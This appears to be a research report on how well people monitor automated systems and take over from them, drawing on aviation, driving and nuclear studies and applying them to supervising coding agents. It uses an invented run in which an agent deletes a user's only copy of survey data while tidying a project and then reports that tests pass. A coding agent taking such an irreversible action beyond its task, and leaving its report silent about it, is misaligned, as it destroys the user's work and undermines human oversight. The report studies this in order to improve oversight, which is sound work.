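Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans presented for their approval, so they do not approve everything they are shown. The four engineers were also most attentive during planning, and Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Part of the gap between the two rejection rates is unrelated to attention. A person may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and a routine command gives her much less to disagree with.

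Experienced users therefore probably concentrate on plans and results and largely ignore the steps in between. There is little evidence that they can pick out the few steps that deserve attention. The testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous, and most of the game's players overlooked a warning just above the prompt. In the invented run, a user watching this way would have read the plan to tidy up the project and the final message that the tests pass, but missed the deletion in between.

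## What monitoring does to readiness to take over

Suppose the researcher has read every line of the feed, sees at once that call 150 was a mistake, and stops the agent. She may still make things worse. She might restore last week's copy of the whole project and lose half an hour of good work, or rerun the tests, see them pass, and decide that nothing important is missing. Paying attention let her spot the mistake, but to fix it she has to know what state the project is in and be able to do the work herself.

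### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that monitoring leaves people poorly prepared to take over. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it could not control the process.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, yet he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual. If so, he has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy corrections.

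The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves in general. Bainbridge thought that people acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind their conclusions about the process, such as what is about to happen and what they intend to do about it, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to build up. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information to go on.

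*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that reports no experiments and sometimes overstates its case. Bainbridge cites Mackworth to support her claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible, but Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals after two hours. Her claims about takeover were plausible in 1983, but they needed testing.

She also distinguished processes that can be shut down easily and with little loss from those that can't. An operator can stop the first kind and then work out what happened, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable in the meantime. A coding agent is usually the first kind, so the researcher can pause it and take an hour to catch up. The researcher loses that advantage if the agent has left a live database half converted while customers are using it.

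### Three levels of situation awareness

Endsley's account of situation awareness divides knowledge of the current state into three levels (perception, understanding and anticipation), which makes it measurable. In the invented run, a researcher with level 1 awareness knows that the agent has deleted a folder. At level 2, she realises that the folder held the only copy of her survey data. At level 3, she expects the analysis scripts to fail the next time somebody runs them.

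A person can have the first level of situation awareness, perceiving information, without the second, understanding what it means. Slides from SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Reading the number correctly would not have helped a pilot who thought it was an angle.

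The standard way to measure situation awareness is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation at moments the participant can't predict, blank the displays, ask questions and compare the answers with the state of the simulation. The questions cover facts, such as an aircraft's altitude, and meaning or the near future, such as which two aircraft will come too close. This is more informative than asking people how aware they feel, because people can't report what they have failed to notice.

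SAGAT blanks the screen and makes people answer from memory, which is a weakness for studying computer work because people doing that work can look things up. Someone who can't name the last three files an agent edited may need only five seconds to find out. A poor score on questions about meaning is more worrying, since nobody can look up the significance of a file they don't recognise as important.

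### When an expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris applied these ideas to takeover in 1995. In their experiment, people chose routes in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. There were five levels of automation:

| Level | Who made the decision |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendation |
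| Consensual | The system, if the person agreed |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoed its choice |
| Full automation | The system, with no part for the person |

The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and those at the three intermediate levels of automation fell in between. Level 2 situation awareness followed the same pattern. People who had used full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as anyone else, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the decision.

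Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing, in which people read the same information but no longer had to do anything with it. If people had just stopped looking, they should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris inferred this change from the pattern of results and did not vary how hard people thought, so other explanations remain possible.

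The consensual level resembles answering approval prompts, and the monitored level resembles watching passively with the ability to interrupt. The experiment gives little reason to expect that readiness to take over differs much between the two. However, choosing a route is a much smaller job than taking over a software project after 150 steps that each depend on earlier ones.

In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people work on a control task that changed over time. The level of automation varied, and the automation failed several times. People recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions, but their situation awareness was higher when it had been choosing which action to take. So awareness does not always fall as automation increases, and good awareness does not guarantee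 a good recovery.

### Controlling a system and monitoring it

The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel studied an earlier step, noticing that a system has changed. In their 1977 paper, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, five flight students followed a moving target on a screen with a cursor. On some trials they moved the cursor with a control stick, and on others they watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor became sluggish because the stick governed mainly its acceleration instead of mainly its speed. The students had six seconds to press a trigger before the system began to return to normal.

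The five students reacted faster when they were in control, which Wickens and Kessel took as the main result. They described controllers as only slightly less accurate. But in the trials without an extra task, the students caught an average of 48% of the changes when controlling and 69% when monitoring, with false-alarm rates of 12% and 14%. Those figures correspond to a d' of about 1.2 for controlling and 1.6 for monitoring. All five students caught more changes when monitoring.

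A flaw in the design may have hidden some of the benefit of control. Each student did both jobs, so they could use what they learned from controlling the cursor when they monitored it. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore split 18 students into three groups for six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored it for three. The second group did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout.

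This time, controllers were both faster and more accurate. Their advantage on a score combining speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in the first study. Monitors performed about as well as before. The advantage grew because controllers did better when they had not also been learning to rely on the display alone.

The group that moved from controlling to monitoring did better than people who were monitoring for the first time. General practice with the equipment doesn't explain this, since the students who monitored throughout did not improve in their second three days. Moving from monitoring to controlling brought no reliable benefit. Students who had monitored first had an advantage on their first day of detecting failures while in control, but lost it by the second. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling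 Dynamic Systems*, describe the same pattern, in which skill transferred from controlling to monitoring but not the other way.

Each group had six people, so that failure to transfer is weak evidence, and the first-day advantage may have been real. The benefit of having controlled the system is better supported. It suggests that a researcher who used to clean up her own projects will be better at spotting an agent's mistakes than a colleague who has only watched agents do it. It also fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

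Other studies found that monitors do better. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews the research and calls it sparse and contradictory. In a 1977 study, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots detected faults more slowly in the part of the flight path they were steering by hand than in a part the autopilot was steering, and missed faults only when steering by hand. But Gawron also cites an experiment in which people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they managed the engine themselves and less than 40% when automation managed it.

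William Rouse suggested in 1981 that control helps if the work gives clues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. This accounts for much of the disagreement. When the cursor became sluggish, the people controlling it had to move the stick differently, which gave them a clue. The landing faults in Ephrath's research were gradual drifts off course, and Wickens and Kessel point out that these did not require pilots to steer in a fundamentally different way. Landing blind is also much harder than following a target.

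Deleting a folder by hand would meet both of Rouse's conditions. The researcher would have to pick the folder, and would probably look inside if she didn't recognise the name. In other cases the watcher may have the advantage. Someone absorbed in writing a complicated function can overlook an error that is obvious to a person looking over her shoulder.

### From noticing to acting

An alert watcher can notice a failure and still respond incorrectly. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which autopilots failed during the final approach. Some pilots misidentified which axis had the problem, some disengaged the wrong axis, and some switched off the whole autopilot, including the parts that were working. The researcher would make the same mistake as this last group if she restored the entire project to recover one folder.

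Subtle failures are especially slow to diagnose. In a simulator, 24 pilots responded to a violent roll within 1 to 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. Automation can make faults subtle. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller may keep correcting for a growing problem until it can no longer compensate, so the operator sees nothing unusual until it is too late. A coding agent can also work around a missing file instead of stopping, so the first visible symptom appears far from the cause.

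One of several proposed reasons why monitoring might leave people worse prepared is that they lose the feedback that comes from acting. A pilot who moves the controls and sees the aircraft respond is constantly testing whether it behaves as expected. Wickens and Kessel thought the people at the controls in their experiment could feel the change in the stick, but when they removed the stick's resistance in a later experiment, people detected failures just as well. The feel of the stick may therefore matter less than knowing what one has just done and what should follow. That would make the theory more relevant to agents, because people can't feel the results of computer work through the keyboard.

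The second explanation is passive processing, which a study of maritime students supports more directly than the navigation experiment. As Gawron describes it, 30 students diagnosed faults with help from a computer. One version made them enter readings from the affected equipment before it gave advice, and the other did the whole diagnosis for them. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered readings also tackled problems in a more structured way. Psychologists have long known that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Bainbridge similarly suspected that a display could be too good, because operators who take it in without effort may learn little about the plant.

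The third explanation is that monitors build a poorer mental model of how the system works and what it will do next. The transfer experiment fits this, because former controllers brought useful knowledge to monitoring. But people form mental models partly through feedback and active thought, so a poorer model is as much a result of the other two mechanisms as a separate explanation.

These mechanisms don't imply that doing more by hand is always better. Bainbridge cites research in which pilots using the autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside were bad, but in more depth during an emergency aboard, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. In Casner and Schooler's cockpit study, pilots using more automation also spent more time thinking ahead. A watcher who uses her spare attention to work out where the agent is heading could know more about what comes next than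 someone busy typing commands.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive processing makes people worse at taking over, takeover should get worse as automation does more of the work. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one stage of the work or also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

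Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's results and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means the measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no overall relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
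| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation can improve performance while it works but worsen it after a failure. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The benefit was fairly consistent across experiments, but the harm was less so. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five of 11, showed no effect in four, and rose in two.

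The ranking method also discards a lot of information. It treats any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counts as showing none. It does not record how much slower or less accurate people became. And the measure of situation awareness included errors such as following the automation's wrong advice, which people may make because they trust the automation too much, even when they understand the situation well.

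The most striking result was that people performed worse after a failure when the automation had chosen what to do than when it had only helped them understand the situation. A coding agent goes further still, because it also runs the commands it chooses. The correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that compared these kinds of system measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. A plausible explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation, but two experiments can't establish how general the effect is.

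Most of the evidence also came from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief equipment by hand and with three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. They handled the fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

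Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model in the same journal, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected first that the test was unfair because a valve in the plant had failed while the automation meant to help with it kept working. A fair test would have had the procedure system break down or recommend a wrong step. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve, or at least not to hinder them.

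They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. It had only eight crews for each order of conditions, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance results.

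The first objection is the most damaging, and it matters for agents. When call 150 deletes the survey data, the automation itself has made the mistake, so we can infer little from the plant study about what the researcher will do next. The study is more relevant to someone using a working agent to repair a server that has failed for other reasons. In that case, a more capable agent may simply make the repair easier.

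The ratings are a weaker argument, because people can feel out of the loop and still perform well. The original reason for the study also still stands despite the reply. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far the effect extends to real work. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and doubted whether anyone can predict performance in complex systems from such experiments at all, because they think these systems differ in kind from simple ones. Skraaning and Jamieson have since proposed a taxonomy of automation failures, which should help because the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a failure.

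### What pilots forget

Monitoring can affect a person's readiness to take over both within a single session and over years. A pilot may lose track of what the aircraft is doing during a flight, but can recover by checking the instruments for a few minutes. A pilot who relies on automation for years may also lose the ability to fly well by hand, which only practice can restore. The experiments on navigation and failing expert systems mostly concern the first problem.

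In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator through routine and abnormal situations with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

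Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they stay mentally involved while supervising. The correlation can't establish that, because pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to stay involved. The study also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown mostly by hand, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined.

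If the same division holds for programmers, someone who has supervised agents for a year may type and edit as fluently as ever but struggle to work out why a program is failing. Mitchell and colleagues worry more about people who use AI while they are still learning, because they may never acquire the skills they would need to take over. A refresher course would do little for someone who never learned those skills.

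The crash of Air France flight 447 involved both kinds of unreadiness, along with several other causes. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to the final report by the French accident investigators, the BEA (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

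The autopilot's disconnection set off a warning, so the pilots did not have to notice a faint signal, and they responded within seconds. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up too far, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until its wings could no longer support it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

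The BEA attributed the accident to a chain of events. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and the pilot who was not flying was slow to notice that his colleague was leaving the flight path. The co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed or for manual flying at high altitude. The investigators also pointed to the crew's surprise when the autopilot disconnected, the breakdown in their cooperation, and the design of the displays. The cockpit had no clear indication that the speed measurements disagreed, and an automatic guidance symbol may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning later became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose.

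The gap in training suggests that the pilots had never properly learned to hand-fly at high altitude, although people often cite the crash as proof that automation had eroded their skills. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so a pilot can spend thousands of hours at high altitude with hardly any practice at hand-flying there. The captain, who had watched none of what led up to the disconnection, came back about a minute and a half after it and did not identify the stall either. By then the instruments showed that the nose was up and the aircraft was descending rapidly, a combination that none of the three men managed to explain. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control of their aircraft, so the hours of monitoring beforehand cannot account for the crash by themselves.

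## Attention and takeover in automated driving

Researchers have measured how well drivers keep watching an automated car and how quickly they take over from it. Most drivers, like the researcher with her coding agent and unlike an airline crew, have no training in supervising machines and no colleague watching with them.

In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary. In conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* cites an estimate that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have partial automation.

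### Missing more hazards as the drive goes on

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). If the 30% is relative to early detections, the decline is about as steep as the worst of the three classic laboratory curves.

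In a follow-up with 60 drivers, accuracy declined less, falling by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, accuracy was about 88% at best, so some drivers were missing hazards before they had much time to tire.

People may watch less carefully in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Attention also declines when people drive by hand, so these results don't show how much of the decline is due to automation. A study that compared manual driving with partial automation in real cars is more informative. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan while responding to a separate detection task. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that vigilance declined more with partial automation, by an amount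 that varied considerably between cars. The study measured how quickly drivers responded to the experimenters' signals, and slower responses are only indirect evidence that drivers would have missed a hazard.

*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) links such declines to underload, because partial automation on a monotonous highway gives the driver very little to do. But the drivers in Greenlee's simulator, like observers in the laboratory, rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

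### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Some drivers fail to intervene even though they are looking in the right direction. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself very reliably, following another vehicle round a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching the obstacle, which had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

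In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one of them stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, but the 76 drivers were better prepared. They had detailed instructions about their responsibility to supervise and were warned if they looked away for too long. Sixty also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car could not detect objects in the road. The warnings kept most drivers' eyes on the road, yet 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Of the 30 drivers who received them, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of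 the 30 who had the same training but received only warnings about looking away.

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle and realised too late that it would not. Three seconds is enough time for a driver who brakes at once, but not for one who first waits two seconds to see what the car will do. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Half an hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced the drivers who crashed more than what they had learned about the car's limits.

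A failure earlier in the drive did not prevent this. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

The evidence that these drivers were attentive is weaker than it first appears. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Ten of the 21 who crashed also said that they had not noticed the obstacle until the vehicle in front swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it first came into view, so some may have looked at it without taking it in. The trust ratings are also weak evidence because drivers gave them afterwards, and those who had crashed may have cited trust to explain why they did nothing.

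The study also had no drivers steering by hand, so we can't tell how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. Some drivers knew it was a controlled test and thought a collision would probably be harmless. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a real road. But several drivers said they saw the obstacle and decided to leave it to the car, so better attention alone would not have helped them. The researcher would make a similar mistake if she saw the agent delete her survey folder and assumed it had already made a copy.

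### How long drivers take to respond

Driving researchers use "takeover time" more narrowly than this report has used "takeover" so far. It usually means the time from a signal, such as a request from the car or a hazard on the road, to the driver's first action on the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

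Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is the best way to see what makes drivers slower or faster. The table gives the average differences, with an asterisk marking those that come from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 seconds slower |
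| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic, compared with none* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request, compared with not* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Request from the car, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
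| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers with more time are probably slower partly by choice, because they can check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure and asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading were slower and varied more. The range shows how much people differ when they set their own pace, but the longest time doesn't measure how fast that driver could have reacted in an emergency.

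Eriksson and Stanton want designers to plan for the range of takeover times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The range matters because takeover times usually have a long right tail, so a substantial minority of drivers need much longer than average, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026).

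In one study that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading needed an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail, a car that allowed only the average time would give about 40% of them too little time. Five percent would need more than 7 seconds, and 1% more than 9.6.

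The published averages are probably too optimistic for ordinary drivers, partly because most of the 129 studies tested each person under several conditions, so people had practice and often expected another takeover. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people adapted as they experienced more events. They looked sooner at an oncoming car that became a hazard and were less likely to react to a pedestrian who did not become one. The averages also exclude people who never respond.

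Drivers may respond faster in real cars, which only 5 of the 129 studies used. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers and calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's analysis. These drivers may have been more practised than ordinary owners, or more alert because the danger was real.

Most of this research concerns people who were free to do something else. Only 62 of the 520 averages come from partial automation, where the driver's job was to watch. The mean response time was 2.14 seconds in those conditions and 2.80 seconds at higher levels of automation. A statistical model that adjusts for urgency, other tasks and the kind of request gives a similar gap, with typical estimates of 1.62 and 2.15 seconds. Drivers who had to watch therefore seem to respond about half a second sooner than those who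 were allowed to stop watching. These figures don't compare them with people who had been driving by hand.

It is also unclear whether people take over more slowly the longer they have been watching. Zhang and colleagues thought the length of the automated drive probably matters, but could not include it in their analysis because many studies did not report it. Driving research has measured both declining attention and takeover, but it provides much less evidence about how one affects the other.

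### Regaining full control

Researchers often treat a takeover as starting when the driver turns the steering wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues stress that they studied how long people took to respond, not how well they drove afterwards. In several studies, drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

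The physical part of a takeover depends mainly on what the driver's body is doing. Moving the hands from a phone or book back to the steering wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. But Liang and colleagues cite research indicating that if the hands are already free, getting ready to steer takes about the same time in different traffic situations. They suggest that this part of the takeover may be largely reflexive.

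The time drivers need to work out what to do depends much more on the traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one. A phone conversation on the quiet road added only about 0.2 seconds. These times were measured up to the driver's first deliberate input, so they exclude any later effort to understand the situation or correct a bad first move.

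Drivers usually take over better when they have more time before the automation reaches its limit. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. Drivers and situations vary too much for either figure to guarantee a successful takeover. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need to take over, but get worse when the extra time is unnecessarily long. One reason is that a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

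### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. The US National Transportation Safety Board analysed the recording in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

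The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of its trip on public roads. For 34% of that time, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last look began six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

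The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its designers allowed. They had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting in such cases, because they worried that it would react violently to false alarms. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than drivers needed in any of the takeover studies.

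The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The takeover research supports this conclusion but leaves some doubt about whether the driver would have avoided the crash entirely. In Zhang's analysis, drivers in urgent situations took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over, and most drivers in the analysis were alerted by a takeover request.

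The operator's gaze record does not look like a gradual vigilance decrement. Her longest look away came more than 23 minutes before the crash, and she had put the phone in the console before setting off. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She clearly watched the road less than the stakes warranted, but a recording of one person can't show whether the car's reliability was the reason, because she might have watched television during any monotonous job.

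The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, but also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. Uber recorded them on camera and could have checked whether they were using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record events. This gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody beside her to notice that she wasn't watching. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible interference between radars.

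The report says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so it is somewhat odd that it names one person's failure to do so as the probable cause. An operator can be responsible for choosing to watch television even if nobody could have stayed perfectly attentive. But if people are as poor at monitoring as the report says, Uber took a large risk by relying mainly on one person's attention for protection in an emergency. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and restored Volvo's safety systems.

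### Monitoring the driver

Uber also installed cameras that detected when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The system immediately alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Many driver monitoring systems work similarly, using a camera to track the driver's eyes or sensors to check for hands on the wheel.

Such warnings can change where drivers look. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who got warnings had their eyes on the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive. However, a person in the back seat triggered those warnings while watching a video of the driver's face, so this result shows what reminders can do when the detection is good.

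Automatic detection of distraction may be much less accurate. The special-issue preface describes a test of four algorithms that used drivers' glances and measurements such as speed and steering. They were right about half the time when drivers were not distracted, and the accuracy of one fell to 30% when drivers were highly distracted. Drivers could learn to ignore a system that often warns them when they are paying attention.

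In the Volvo study, nine drivers crashed in the group that got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, and seven of them were holding it shortly beforehand. A monitoring system can confirm that a driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel, but those measurements don't show whether the driver expects the car to brake.

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues still find no agreed takeover time for all situations. They propose that cars predict how long the driver will need at that moment and add a safety margin, an approach they consider promising but in need of further research. To do this, a car would have to judge how ready the driver is, and the four algorithms had trouble detecting even whether drivers were distracted.

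## Taking over an agent run after watching it

Anyone watching an agent can stop it with one keypress, but they then have to take over its work. A researcher who stops her agent at minute 33 has a half-changed project, a missing folder and several decisions to make. It is hard to say how well watching has prepared her for them, because nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which is to give the same broken run to people who watched it, people who did the work themselves and people who have just arrived, and then compare their repairs.

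The most closely related studies offer some evidence that a person who watched the agent knows more about what it did than someone new to the run. But the watcher may know little about the agent's assumptions, which she often needs to know to fix the problem.

### What a person taking over has to find out

The researcher needs to know five things before she can safely continue the work herself or hand it back to the agent.

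| What she needs to know | In the survey-data run | Where she can look |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and its constraints | Tidy the project without losing any data | Her instructions and her own memory |
| What has changed | A folder is missing, and the agent has made 15 more calls since | The feed and the files themselves |
| What the agent assumed | That the folder held leftovers | The agent's messages, if they mention it |
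| Which steps she can undo | Most edits, but not a deletion by shell command | Saved copies and backups |
| What is still running | Perhaps a test or script that the agent started | The computer's list of running programs |

Even though the goal is hers, she may not be thinking of everything it requires. She probably never told the agent to keep the survey data, because that seemed too obvious to mention. She will notice that deleting the data is wrong only if she has that requirement in mind.

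The agent's assumptions are harder to identify. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the web agent Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts that finished, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this: Magentic-UI had mentioned it to one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

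Agents often display some of their reasoning, and such assumptions might appear there. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners say they skip this text or give up on it because it is too long or takes too much attention. One felt that following it too closely would make them a "maintainer of AI" instead of a user.

After a person pauses an agent, programs it started can keep running, and the agent may still hold passwords or keys to other systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that a person must be able to revoke an agent's credentials and restore a safe state, as well as pause it.

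### Whether there is time to intervene

A watcher can prevent a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

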